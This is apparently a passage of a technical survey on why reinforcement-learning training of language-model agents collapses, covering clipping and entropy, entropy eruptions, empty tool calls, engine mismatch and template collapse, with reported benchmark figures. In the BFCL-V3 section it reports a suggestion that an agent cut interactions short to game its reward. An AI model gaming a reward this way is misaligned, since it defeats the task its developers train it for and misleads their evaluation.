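Many training recipes keep entropy up by changing the clipping rule. The usual setting of 0.2 clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one at 0.8 and 1.2, so a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the objective stops rewarding the increase. A token at 90% never reaches the upper limit, because that would require a probability of 108%. The upper limit therefore limits increases in rare tokens, which would raise entropy.

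DAPO raises the upper clipping limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. Petrenko and colleagues found that these values kept entropy stable. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the two limits separately on mathematics. Removing the upper limit raised entropy, and removing the lower one reduced it.

Rounding can undo this remedy. Many training systems store log-probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds values near −5 to the nearest 1/32. The code computes the ratio for clipping by exponentiating the difference between two rounded values. Exponentiation magnifies upward errors more than downward ones, so the computed ratio is too high on average. Petrenko and colleagues show that rare tokens then hit the upper limit too soon, while tokens whose probability is falling hit the lower limit too late. This has the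 opposite effect to DAPO's change and lowers entropy.

Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies based on the covariance. Clip-Cov leaves a small share of the high-covariance tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page from the same team, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 45.8% on seven mathematics benchmarks with GRPO, 47.2% with asymmetric clipping, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. A 7-billion-parameter model gained at most 2 points.

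Rewarding entropy directly is less reliable. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment in which GRPO had lost most of its entropy after about 175 steps. A run with a plain entropy bonus began to fluctuate wildly around the same step, and its test score stopped improving too.

Clip-Cov can fail as well. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports one run, with a 7-billion-parameter model that had no tools, in which the model solved 60.8% of MATH500 at step 3,600 but only 0.2% of it 400 steps later, and its accuracy never recovered. The responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Around the time of the collapse, all the rollouts in most groups received the same reward, which makes their advantages zero, so training had little signal to repair the policy.

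### Entropy eruptions in agents

Agents can show a different pattern, in which entropy repeatedly falls, shoots up and then subsides. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) reports this pattern in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The models were trained with GRPO and GiGPO on ALFWorld, WebShop and question answering with a search engine.

Early in training, the agent mostly learns to write valid tool calls, and entropy falls as it stops producing malformed ones. Li and colleagues explain this with a lemma that treats the reward as a product, equal to 1 only if the format and the answer are both right. If a model writes valid calls 20% of the time and, independently, would choose the right actions 60% of the time, it succeeds in 12% of attempts. Raising the rate of valid calls by one percentage point adds 0.6 points to the success rate, while raising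 the rate of right actions by one point adds only 0.2. If both are equally easy to improve, training improves the format first.

Entropy then rises sharply, which Li and colleagues attribute to *gradient interference*. Each rollout has a gradient, the direction of weight change that would make that rollout more likely. If two rollouts have similar gradients, an update that makes one less likely also makes the other less likely. In their second lemma, they express the overlap between two gradients as a sum over pairs of tokens, one from each rollout. Each term includes the similarity of the model's internal states at the two tokens, multiplied by a factor that depends on which tokens the model chose.

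That factor can be positive or negative. If two rollouts reach the same internal state and the model has a 50% chance of writing either of two tokens, the factor is +0.5 when the rollouts choose the same token and −0.5 when they choose different ones. Punishing a failed rollout therefore makes the text it shares with a successful one less likely, but can make the successful rollout's text more likely where the two differ. Both effects are stronger when the internal states are similar. In agent tasks, the shared text is likely to include the tool-call syntax and many ordinary actions.

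Successful rollouts also raise the probability of the shared text, so the net effect depends on whether they outweigh the failures. According to the third lemma, the average log-probability of the group changes in proportion to $\sum_j A_j c_j$, where $A_j$ is the advantage of rollout $j$ and $c_j$ is its average gradient overlap with the group. If every rollout had the same overlap, the sum would be zero, because the advantages add up to zero. Suppose two successes have an overlap of 2 each and two failures have an overlap of 3 each. With advantages of +1 and −1, the sum is 2 + 2 − 3 − 3 = −2, so the group's average log-probability falls. A corollary shows that every rollout can lose probability, including the successful ones, if all the gradients are similar and those of the failures are sufficiently larger.

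The last lemma is the covariance formula with the sign reversed. By this stage, valid rollouts are the most probable ones, so if they lose probability, the covariance becomes negative and entropy has to rise.

Li and colleagues checked several of these steps. The log-probability of valid and of correct rollouts did decline during training. They also measured the overlap for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WebShop just before and just after an eruption. Before the eruption, rollouts with negative advantages had clearly larger overlaps than those with positive advantages. Afterwards, the relationship between advantage and overlap was much flatter and partly reversed. The timing fits the theory, but a comparison around one eruption cannot show that the interference caused it.

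Li and colleagues also found that the internal states of successful and failed rollouts overlapped heavily, and that agent rollouts clustered more tightly than responses to UltraFeedback, a set of general chat prompts. The comparison with chat doesn't explain why entropy stays low in mathematics. For that, they would need to show that rollouts on mathematics problems are also less similar to each other than agent rollouts are.

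During an eruption, the distribution is flatter, so the policy samples more low-quality text. At each checkpoint, Li and colleagues collected 1,024 rollouts and counted repeated sentences within each response. For WebShop, they also counted how often the agent selected a product attribute that was not on the page. Both rates rose during eruptions, as did format errors.

The eruption ends because the more varied rollouts interfere with each other less, so training can again raise the probability of the successful ones. As the policy concentrates on those, its rollouts become similar and the cycle starts again. Some faults in the output persist, because a rollout with duplicated sentences may still buy the right product, and its positive advantage then reinforces the duplication. In some runs, these faults became more common after the entropy had fallen.

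A KL penalty did not prevent the eruptions. The ALFWorld and WebShop runs used a coefficient of 0.01, ten times the value for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

### Separating good rollouts from bad ones

If similar internal states cause the interference, making them less similar should help. Li and colleagues tested this with SEAL, which adds a small classifier during training. The classifier reads the model's internal state at each token and predicts whether the token comes from a successful rollout. Its prediction error becomes part of the training loss, which pushes the states of successful and failed rollouts apart. These are the success rates with GRPO:

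| Model | ALFWorld | ALFWorld with SEAL | WebShop | WebShop with SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82.6% | 89.3% | 0.0% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 87.2% | 94.4% | 73.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.1% | 95.7% | 63.3% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.0% | 83.8% | 77.0% | 80.1% |

SEAL also smoothed the entropy curves and reduced duplicated sentences. A GPT-4 judge, told to look for nonsense, repetition and off-task filler, generally gave SEAL's outputs better scores.

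The small Llama model went from 0% to 79.69% on WebShop when SEAL was added. In the run without SEAL, its reward had collapsed to zero after an eruption. But the same model reached 75.0% with GiGPO and no SEAL, so it could learn the task without the extra loss. One collapsed run and one successful run are too few to tell how much SEAL reduces the risk of collapse.

Averages over three random seeds give a better idea of the usual benefit. The larger Llama model improved from 67.1% to 77.0% on WebShop, a gain well beyond the variation between seeds. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained about 1 point on each task, which is within that variation. SEAL's results support the interference account, but predicting success from internal states might also help the model in other ways, such as by teaching it to recognise when an attempt is going wrong.

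### Control tokens and empty tool calls

A run can also end with the agent writing almost nothing. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models on BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which an agent uses several tools during a conversation with a user. The agent received a reward of 1 if it made the necessary calls and left the simulated system in the right final state, and 0 otherwise.

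The models mark a tool call with an opening and a closing tag, and end each turn with another marker. These *control tokens* tell the surrounding program what to do with the text. Hao and colleagues sorted the outputs into four states:

| State | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Healthy tool call | A valid call between matching tags |
| Healthy response | Ordinary text with no tool tags, then the end-of-turn marker |
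| Polluted | Ordinary text with stray tags, or a call with a missing tag or a marker in the wrong place |
| Collapsed | The end-of-turn marker alone, or an opening tag and the marker with nothing useful between them |

Qwen2.5-1.5B initially produced normal replies and tool calls. Fragments of tool tags then began to appear in its ordinary replies, and eventually it wrote little except empty calls. The reward dropped suddenly, while the KL divergence jumped and stayed high. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so even a divergence of 100 would have produced a penalty of 0.01, a hundredth of the reward for success.

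Hao and colleagues attribute the collapse to RL amplifying the control tokens, but they don't explain why it amplifies these tokens in particular. The low success rate probably contributed. The untrained model solved about 3% of tasks in the three training categories. If every task had a 3% chance of success, about three quarters of groups of eight rollouts would contain no success. A lone success in a group gets an unusually large advantage, so any oddity in the few successful rollouts would have a large influence on training.

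The task may also have favoured empty turns. In two of the three categories, the user leaves out necessary information or the agent lacks a necessary tool. The right response at that point is to make no call, so an empty turn might pass the check. Hao and colleagues suggest that the model may cut the interaction short to gain reward or avoid penalties, which would make the collapse a way of gaming the reward. But the collapsed model scored 0% on BFCL-V3, so the behaviour brought no benefit in the end.

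Its skill with tools seems to have survived. Hao and colleagues tested the models on ACEBench, another benchmark of tool use, once with the tool-call format from training and once with ACEBench's own format. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Training | BFCL-V3 | ACEBench, training format | ACEBench, new format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 31.6% | 26.0% |
| GRPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.8% |
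| Fine-tuning | 16.8% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 17.3% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| GRPO alternating with fine-tuning on failed tasks | 20.0% | 21.6% | 8.8% |
| The same, with written reflections | 25.8% | 25.8% | 12.0% |

The model trained with GRPO completed no tasks in the training format, but it did almost as well as the untrained model in the new format. This is good evidence that the collapse was tied to particular control tokens. The evidence covers only simple skills, because the untrained model also scored zero on the multi-turn tasks in the new format. It also doesn't show that RL had taught the model anything.

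### Alternating with fine-tuning

The remedy that worked best, shown in the last two rows of the table, alternated periods of GRPO with periods of supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions to the tasks where every rollout had failed. In the stronger version, the agent also trained on analyses of its attempts written by another model, GPT-5 mini. Qwen3-1.7B also benefited. It scored 12.5% untrained, 1.5% after GRPO alone, 23.3% with the alternating method and 19.5% when the analyses were added.

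On ACEBench, the alternating methods scored less than half as high as the untrained model with the new format, and 6 to 10 points below it even with the training format. The fine-tuning had taught the model one way of writing tool calls so thoroughly that it struggled with any other. GRPO alone ruined the model's ability to use the training format but left its ability to use the new one intact.

Mixing outside help into the GRPO updates did not work. In one version, a correct solution replaced one of the eight rollouts. In another, two of the eight came from a prompt with a hint, which the training code removed before the update. The four resulting models scored between 0% and 1.5% on BFCL-V3. In each case, the update treated text as the policy's own response to a prompt, although the policy had not generated the text from that prompt.

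Something similar may have happened to Qwen3, which scored 0% after fine-tuning followed by GRPO. Hao and colleagues blame the collapse on an inconsistency between the two stages. During RL, they put an empty pair of thinking tags before each action to turn off the model's reasoning mode, but the fine-tuning data had no such tags.

### Clipping and failed rollouts

*ARLArena* systematically compares update rules for agents. Wang and colleagues stabilized their GRPO baseline on ALFWorld before varying the clipping. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts raised the success rate by 21 percentage points, a penalty for format errors added 7 points, and a KL penalty added 18.

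Two of the methods, SAPO and CISPO, reduce or cap a token's influence when its ratio leaves the usual clipping range, but still let the token affect the update. Both learned quickly at first and then collapsed around step 130. The gradients and the KL divergence exploded, and the share of validly formatted actions dropped sharply.

Most of the damage came from failed attempts. As SAPO collapsed, the probability ratios of more and more tokens fell below the clipping band, and most of these tokens were in sequences with a negative advantage. A low ratio means that earlier updates have already made the text less likely. Ordinary clipping would stop lowering its probability at that point, but gentle clipping continues to lower it. This decrease has no limit, and the lost probability shifts to other text, which may be no better.

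Wang and colleagues tried three ways to stabilise the two methods on ALFWorld, where GRPO reached 62.4%:

| Change | CISPO | SAPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 25.2% |
| Stronger KL penalty (0.05) | 38.5% | 48.1% |
| Larger batch per update | 21.6% | 64.3% |
| Ignore failed sequences with low ratios | 78.9% | 76.9% |

Ignoring the failed sequences was the only change that helped both SAPO and CISPO a lot. The stronger KL penalty helped SAPO but made CISPO worse, so increasing the penalty does not reliably fix this kind of collapse.

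Another method, GSPO, was stable without any masking and reached 78.6%. It clips whole sequences according to the geometric mean of their token ratios. Suppose one token in a 200-token response has a ratio of 0.2 and the others have a ratio of 1. The mean is $0.2^{1/200}$, or about 0.992. This is below the lower limit of 0.9997 that GSPO's developers suggest, so if the response had failed, it would be clipped and none of its tokens would affect the update. Ordinary clipping would remove only the token with the ratio of 0.2.

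Fresh data also helped. GRPO's success rate fell from 60.8% to 52.7% when Wang and colleagues generated more rollouts before each round of updates, so that the later updates used older data. Their final method, SAMPO, combines GSPO's clipping, GiGPO's credit for individual steps, and the filter that discards groups with identical results. It reached a 92.7% success rate on ALFWorld. The filter had lowered the success rate on ALFWorld when used with GRPO and GiGPO, so its effect depends on the rest of the training method.

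### Instability after tool calls

A problem may build up in one part of a rollout while the averages look normal. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes long training runs in which loss, reward, entropy and average KL divergence all stayed stable while a problem grew in the text after tool calls.

Microsoft measured how far each token's probability had moved from a reference policy, using the absolute logarithm of the ratio between the token's probabilities under the current and reference policies. The 95th percentile of this measure stayed level or fell for text before tool calls, but rose steadily for text after them. The explanation is that tool outputs put the agent in situations that are unusual for the reference policy, which then gives many tokens a low probability. Even a modest change to the policy can then produce a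 very large ratio.

This is easy to miss in an average. Suppose 99% of tokens have a ratio of 1 and the remaining 1% have a ratio of 10. The average absolute log-ratio is only 0.023, but the average squared ratio, which determines how noisy the updates are, is 1.99, about twice its value if every ratio were 1.

Microsoft reproduced the pattern in a small experiment with an open model, and the growth largely disappeared when it restricted what the tools could return. The post gives few numbers, and Microsoft says the experiments were short and designed for diagnosis. They show growing instability but not a collapse. The pattern matches the SimpleTIR rollout described earlier, in which improbable tokens appeared after the interpreter's output and led to nonsense.

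### When two engines disagree

A rival explanation is that these failures come from numerical differences within the RL system, not from agents or rewards. Most RL systems use one program, the inference engine, to generate rollouts quickly, and another, the training engine, to compute the updates. Both load the same weights, but they do the arithmetic differently and round at every step, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Researchers call this *training-inference mismatch*.

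The training and inference engines usually differ only slightly, but *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example of a larger difference in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. After "The problem states", the inference engine continued with "that", while the training engine's first choice was a colon and a line break.

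To test whether the mismatch between the inference and training engines' probabilities matters, the paper introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's exactly. In the main test, a 30-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics with one update per batch. With a standard inference engine, its training reward rose to 0.574, then fell to 0.255 after step 280. With VeXact, it reached 0.753 and kept improving. The two runs differed only in the inference engine, which is strong evidence that mismatch alone can make a run collapse.

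A smaller model trained with GRPO gave a similar result. Its reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With the standard engine, the reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped almost to zero after step 1,665. The usual KL estimates stayed nearly flat during the first decline. Using the inference engine's probabilities in the ratio prevented the final crash, but the reward still fell to about 0.4.

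That 30-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. According to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), mismatch is worse in such models because a tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks a token passes through.

A single token may be enough to start a collapse if the inference and training engines assign it very different probabilities. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, describes tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the inference engine but only about 0.01 in the training engine, in sequences where the probabilities of other tokens differed by about 0.001. As these tokens became more common, entropy exploded and the gradients surged. Strict filtering kept the affected data out of training, while other fixes only delayed the explosion by a few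 steps.

Mismatch can also be partly a result of instability. *Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that mismatch changes during training and that smaller updates suppress it. A run that is already unstable for another reason may therefore develop a larger mismatch, which makes the instability worse.

### Agreements and conflicts

Li et al. and Wang et al. both trace collapse to the updates that make failed rollouts less likely. In SimpleTIR, excluding rollouts with broken turns worked much better than training on them, which also suggests this cause. The proposed mechanisms differ, but both could operate in the same run. Interference can happen on the first update after the rollouts, when every ratio is still 1, while the damage in *ARLArena* comes from text that earlier updates have already suppressed.

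Accounts disagree about how entropy changes during agent training. Li and colleagues present entropy eruptions as the characteristic pattern, but Petrenko and colleagues found that several algorithms lost entropy early on AppWorld, a benchmark of coding agents that operate simulated apps. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports an agent run in which entropy under Clip-Cov fell only slightly, from about 0.73 to 0.64. Eruptions therefore depend on the task or the training recipe, but nobody has shown which features matter.

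Broken tool calls can occur when entropy is very high or very low. In the eruptions, the policy spreads its probability over many kinds of text, including malformed calls. The agent that Hao and colleagues trained ended up writing the same empty call almost every time, which implies very low entropy. Measuring entropy also fails to detect *template collapse*, the subject of the next section, in which the reasoning stays varied and well formed but no longer depends on the task.

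Average KL divergence is an equally inconsistent warning sign. It jumped when the reward collapsed in the BFCL-V3 and *ARLArena* runs, but it barely moved in Microsoft's runs or during the early decline in the smaller VeXact comparison. Microsoft's remedy is to look at the extremes separately for text after tool calls, which might catch some cases that the averages miss.

Interference and mismatch are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because both would make entropy explode and rewards fall. In the VeXact study, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the opposite direction to their advantages during the first ten steps on GSM8K with the standard engine, but none did with VeXact. If interference were strong there, some should have moved the wrong way even with matching engines. However, GSM8K is a single-turn task, and Li and colleagues expect strong interference only after an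 agent has mastered the tool format.

The VeXact experiments measured rewards on mathematics tasks, so they don't show whether engine mismatch produces duplicated sentences or empty tool calls. A direct test would repeat the WebShop runs with matching engines. If the degenerate outputs continued, interference would be the better explanation. If they stopped, researchers would have to reconsider many reports of instability in agents.

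## Agent training runs in which reasoning stops depending on the task

An agent can write fluent reasoning and valid tool calls even when the reasoning has little to do with its task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, described an early form of this problem. They trained small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and PPO on Bandit, Sokoban, FrozenLake and WebShop. In Bandit, the agent chooses once between two options with suggestive names, such as Phoenix, which always gives a reward of 0.15, and Dragon, which gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. In Sokoban, it pushes a box onto a target. In FrozenLake, it crosses a slippery grid with holes, and only a third of its moves go in the intended direction. Each training step used 8 prompts with 16 rollouts each.

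### The Echo Trap

On Bandit and Sokoban, the agents improved at first and then collapsed. Before training, the Bandit agent made various guesses about what the names of the two arms might imply. By step 150, its answers had converged on sentences like "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon", with no reason given. Wang, Wang and colleagues call this the *Echo Trap*. A line of reasoning happens to earn a reward, so the policy produces it more often, which reinforces it further.

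In Bandit, Dragon gives a higher reward on average, so an agent loses no reward by always writing the same sentence. Reasoning did help in a version of the game that reversed the names' usual associations, where an agent trained to reason succeeded 67.6% of the time, compared with 56.3% for one trained without reasoning. In Sokoban, reasoning made little difference (21.5% versus 20.7%), and its length fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps.

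Outcome rewards also reinforced mistaken reasoning. In one Sokoban rollout, the agent wrote that it needed to "push the target", which is impossible, but it solved the puzzle two turns later. The score covered the whole rollout, so training rewarded the mistaken sentence along with the rest.

A month before *RAGEN*, *GTR* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported something similar in an agent that reads images. The agent was learning a card game in which the player combines numbers to make 24. During training, it began writing the same thought, that it should append "10" to the formula, in situations where that was wrong.

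*RAGEN* examines three quantities for warning signs of collapse, including the standard deviation of rewards within a group of rollouts and the size of the gradient. On FrozenLake with PPO, the standard deviation dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. On Bandit, the standard deviation bottomed out around step 70, before the reward peaked at step 120. On Sokoban, it fell together with the average reward near step 10, so it gave no warning. The gradient spiked later, at step 90 on FrozenLake, 170 on Bandit and 110 on Sokoban, and the runs rarely recovered afterward.

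A falling standard deviation of reward can also mean that the agent is succeeding. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the success rate is $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 at a 50% success rate, 0.22 at 95% and zero for a perfect agent. Entropy, the third sign, is also ambiguous. The paper's introduction lists a drop in entropy as a sign of the Echo Trap, but its detailed results associate collapse with rapid rises or erratic swings in entropy, and healthy learning with a steady decline.

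The proposed remedy, StarPO-S, trains only on the prompts whose rollouts vary most in reward, by default the top 25%. It also removes the KL penalty and uses DAPO's asymmetric clipping. On FrozenLake with PPO, keeping 75% of the prompts extended stable training from 100 steps to 140, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse. Filtering helped GRPO less. The agents still did poorly at the tasks despite the more stable training. StarPO-S reached 20.3% on Sokoban, while supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a search program reached 74.6%.

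### Varied text that ignores the task

A year later, much of the same team described a failure less obvious than the Bandit agent's repetition. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) call it *template collapse*. The agent writes varied reasoning for each task, but the reasoning would fit any other task just as well.

Let $X$ be everything in the agent's context before it reasons, and $Z$ the reasoning it then writes. Information theory gives the identity

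$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

$H(Z)$ is the entropy of the reasoning over all tasks together. $H(Z \mid X)$ is the average entropy of the reasoning when the task is fixed. The *mutual information* $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about the agent's task.

For example, suppose there are four equally likely puzzles, and whenever the agent has several texts to choose from, it picks each equally often. Measuring in bits (logarithms to base 2), the four regimes that Wang, Gui and colleagues distinguish look like this:

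| Regime | What the agent writes | Entropy within a puzzle | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | Four texts for each puzzle, 16 in all | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Compressed reasoning | One text for each puzzle, four in all | 0 | 2 bits |
| Template collapse | The same four texts for every puzzle | 2 bits | 0 |
| Low-entropy collapse | One text for every puzzle | 0 | 0 |

Developers usually monitor the entropy within a prompt, which is 2 bits for both diverse reasoning and template collapse. If an agent went from compressed reasoning to template collapse, its entropy would rise, and a developer might mistake the rise for healthy exploration. The Dragon sentences are closer to low-entropy collapse, which an entropy monitor would detect.

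In the unfiltered training run that *RAGEN-2* plots, the estimated mutual information fell before the success rate did. The paper calls template collapse invisible to entropy, but entropy rose sharply in that run. Anyone who knew about the entropy eruptions described in the previous section might have treated the rise as a warning, but entropy could not show whether the reasoning still depended on the task.

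Checking the output format does not help detect the problem either, since some runs had near-perfect formatting but low mutual information. Reasoning length is also not a useful signal, because it fell in all eight runs that the paper plots, including one that used the paper's remedy.

### Matching reasoning to its prompt

Nobody can calculate the mutual information exactly, because there are too many possible texts. *RAGEN-2* estimates it by testing whether each reasoning text can be traced back to its prompt. The policy computes how probable the text is after each prompt in the batch, and the test succeeds if the probability is highest for the true prompt.

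Suppose a batch contains four Sokoban puzzles, and the agent writes one of the following texts for puzzle A. The numbers are invented log-probabilities of each text after each puzzle:

| Text written for puzzle A | A | B | C | D | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The box is two squares left of the target" | −20 | −31 | −35 | −40 | A (right) |
| "I will push the box onto the target" | −14.2 | −14.0 | −14.1 | −14.3 | B (wrong) |

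The specific text clearly matches puzzle A. The generic text fits all four puzzles about equally well, so its match depends on small differences in wording. If all the agent's reasoning were this generic, the test's accuracy would be about 25%, the chance rate for four puzzles. With 64 prompts, the chance rate is 1.6%.

A finer version of the measure starts with the text's log-probability after its own prompt and subtracts the logarithm of its average probability across all the prompts. In the example, the difference is 1.39 for the specific text and about −0.06 for the generic one. The code then divides the difference by the number of tokens. Both versions reuse the training rollouts and need no additional model.

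*RAGEN-2* also proves that mixing a template into an agent's reasoning reduces mutual information at least proportionally. If 30% of the reasoning comes from a source that doesn't depend on the prompt, the mutual information falls by at least 30%.

An agent can score high even if its reasoning is poor. If it merely copied the puzzle's layout into its reasoning, it would pass the matching test every time. The per-token score also has a ceiling that is higher for shorter texts, because the difference can't exceed the logarithm of the number of prompts before it is divided by the number of tokens. This makes checkpoints harder to compare when reasoning shrinks during training.

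### How well the measure tracks performance

Wang, Gui and colleagues compared runs with different strengths of KL penalty, entropy bonus (a direct reward for high entropy) and filtering. Across these runs, the best version of the mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success. The entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14.

A correlation of +0.39 is moderate. Its square is 0.15, so the ranking by mutual information accounts for about 15% of the variation in the ranking by success. If the two quantities followed a bell-shaped joint distribution, choosing the run with higher mutual information from a random pair would identify the more successful run about 63% of the time, and would be wrong for more than a third of pairs. Choosing the run with higher entropy would be right about 45% of the time, slightly worse than a coin flip.

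The choice of runs may also explain part of the correlation. Some runs used the filter described below, which tended to raise both mutual information and success. That would produce a correlation between the two even if neither affected the other.

In some of the paper's experiments, matching accuracy and task success did not rise together. On Sokoban, one filtering rule gave a peak success rate of 45%, the highest in the comparison, but a matching accuracy of only 36%. The unfiltered run matched 54% of its texts correctly but peaked at 17% success. Filtering prompts by response length gave the highest matching accuracy, 91%, but success peaked at 16% and the run collapsed.

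### When every rollout scores alike

*RAGEN-2* traces template collapse to prompts whose rollouts all get similar scores. When the scores are identical, every advantage is zero, but the KL penalty and the entropy bonus still apply, because neither depends on the reward.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with binary rewards, if $k$ of $G$ rollouts succeed, GRPO's update is the contrast between the successful and failed rollouts multiplied by $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. For a group of 16, this factor is 0.5 with eight successes, 0.24 with one, and zero with none or 16.

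To check this in training, Wang, Gui and colleagues sorted prompts into six equal buckets by reward variance. The task gradient grew steadily from the lowest-variance bucket to the highest, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed flat. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* found the same imbalance on mathematics problems, with the KL term dominating the update when a model's rollouts on a problem all scored the same.

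Wang, Gui and colleagues then trained four Sokoban agents, each on one quarter of the prompts in every batch:

| Prompts used | Success | Mutual-information measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

This is good evidence that training on low-variance prompts weakens the link between task and reasoning. Entropy would have been a poor indicator of this, since it was nearly as high in the worst quarter as in the best.

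Random noise could also cause the damage, so the experiment doesn't show that the KL and entropy terms do. In the lowest bucket, task gradients remained sizeable even though they contained almost no useful information. GRPO amplifies this noise by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Sokoban subtracts 0.1 from the reward for each action. Suppose 15 failed rollouts score −1.0 and another failure, one action shorter, scores −0.9. The shorter failure gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as a lone success among 16 attempts, so training strongly reinforces its reasoning even though it only saved one action.

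### Can regularization cause templates?

If *RAGEN-2* is right, terms that developers add to keep training stable can themselves cause a kind of drift. The case is much stronger for the entropy bonus than for the KL penalty.

The paper calls both terms input-agnostic because they act on every prompt regardless of its reward. But when all responses earn the same reward, the best policy under the KL penalty is the reference model, whose reasoning normally depends on the prompt, so the penalty doesn't pull responses to different prompts towards the same text. An appendix to *RAGEN-2* proves that a policy that stays close enough to the reference model on every prompt must have nearly the same mutual information as the reference model.

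An entropy bonus on its own favours writing every possible text equally often, whatever the task. With both terms and no difference in reward, the optimal policy is

$$\pi(z \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x)^{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}/(\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}+\lambda_H)}$$

where $\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}$ and $\lambda_H$ are the weights of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. In *RAGEN*'s basic setup both weights were 0.001, which makes the exponent one half.

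Suppose the reference model has only two choices, and writes "push left" 90% of the time for one puzzle and "push right" 90% of the time for another. Taking the square root of each probability and rescaling so they sum to 1 lowers each 90% to 75%. Entropy within a puzzle rises from 0.47 to 0.81 bits, while mutual information falls from 0.53 to 0.19 bits. The text becomes more varied but depends less on the puzzle, as in template collapse. Without the entropy bonus, the exponent would be 1 instead of 1/2, and the probabilities would not change.

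This calculation describes where the two terms would lead if nothing opposed them, and a real run might stop well short of that point. The experiments give it little support. When Wang, Gui and colleagues varied the strengths of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, entropy changed much more than mutual information did. If these terms were erasing the link to the task, weakening them should have restored it. In another set of plots, mutual information held steady in runs labelled as using KL or entropy regularization but fell sharply in the unfiltered baseline. The calculation would not predict this for the entropy bonus.

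Regularization could cause reasoning templates in principle, but these experiments do not show that it did. A direct test would train agents only on low-variance prompts, with and without the KL penalty and entropy bonus. If templates still appeared without those two terms, noise would be the better explanation. *RAGEN* got longer stable training by removing the KL penalty, but it kept the entropy bonus and did not measure mutual information.

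The KL penalty could still help preserve a template if developers reset the reference model to a policy that has already collapsed into one.

### Filtering prompts by reward variance

*RAGEN-2*'s remedy, *SNR-Aware Filtering* (SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio), skips prompts whose rollouts have similar scores. It ranks the prompts in a batch by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for 90% of the total variance. If eight prompts have variances of 6, 5, 4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the total is 16 and the target is 14.4, so the filter keeps only the first three. On Sokoban, it kept an average of 3.2 of 8 prompts. Updating on fewer prompts also cut the time per training step by 26% to 41%.

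These are the peak success rates without and with the filter. MetaMathQA consists of mathematics problems, and Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Training | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Qwen2.5-3B | 12.9% → 28.9% | 67.0% → 77.9% | 92.6% → 93.2% | 97.9% → 97.9% |
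| DAPO, Qwen2.5-3B | 16.2% → 21.3% | 66.8% → 68.9% | 90.8% → 93.6% | 95.7% → 97.3% |
| GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% → 21.1% | 70.9% → 67.9% | 91.2% → 92.4% | 95.7% → 97.9% |
| Dr. GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% → 11.7% | 23.2% → 23.8% | 91.2% → 92.6% | 96.5% → 97.9% |
| PPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4% → 47.3% | 85.0% → 84.4% | 84.0% → 95.7% | 97.7% → 98.0% |
| PPO, Llama 3.2 3B | 24.4% → 43.2% | 84.6% → 84.4% | 86.1% → 89.8% | 99.2% → 98.0% |

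Across all models, the filter improved 30 of 40 results. The largest gains were on FrozenLake, where a vision-language model's score rose from 16.0% to 69.5% with text input and from 19.5% to 79.0% with images. FrozenLake was much less slippery here than in *RAGEN*, with 98% of moves going as intended. Gains on Sokoban were usually large, while Countdown left little room for improvement.

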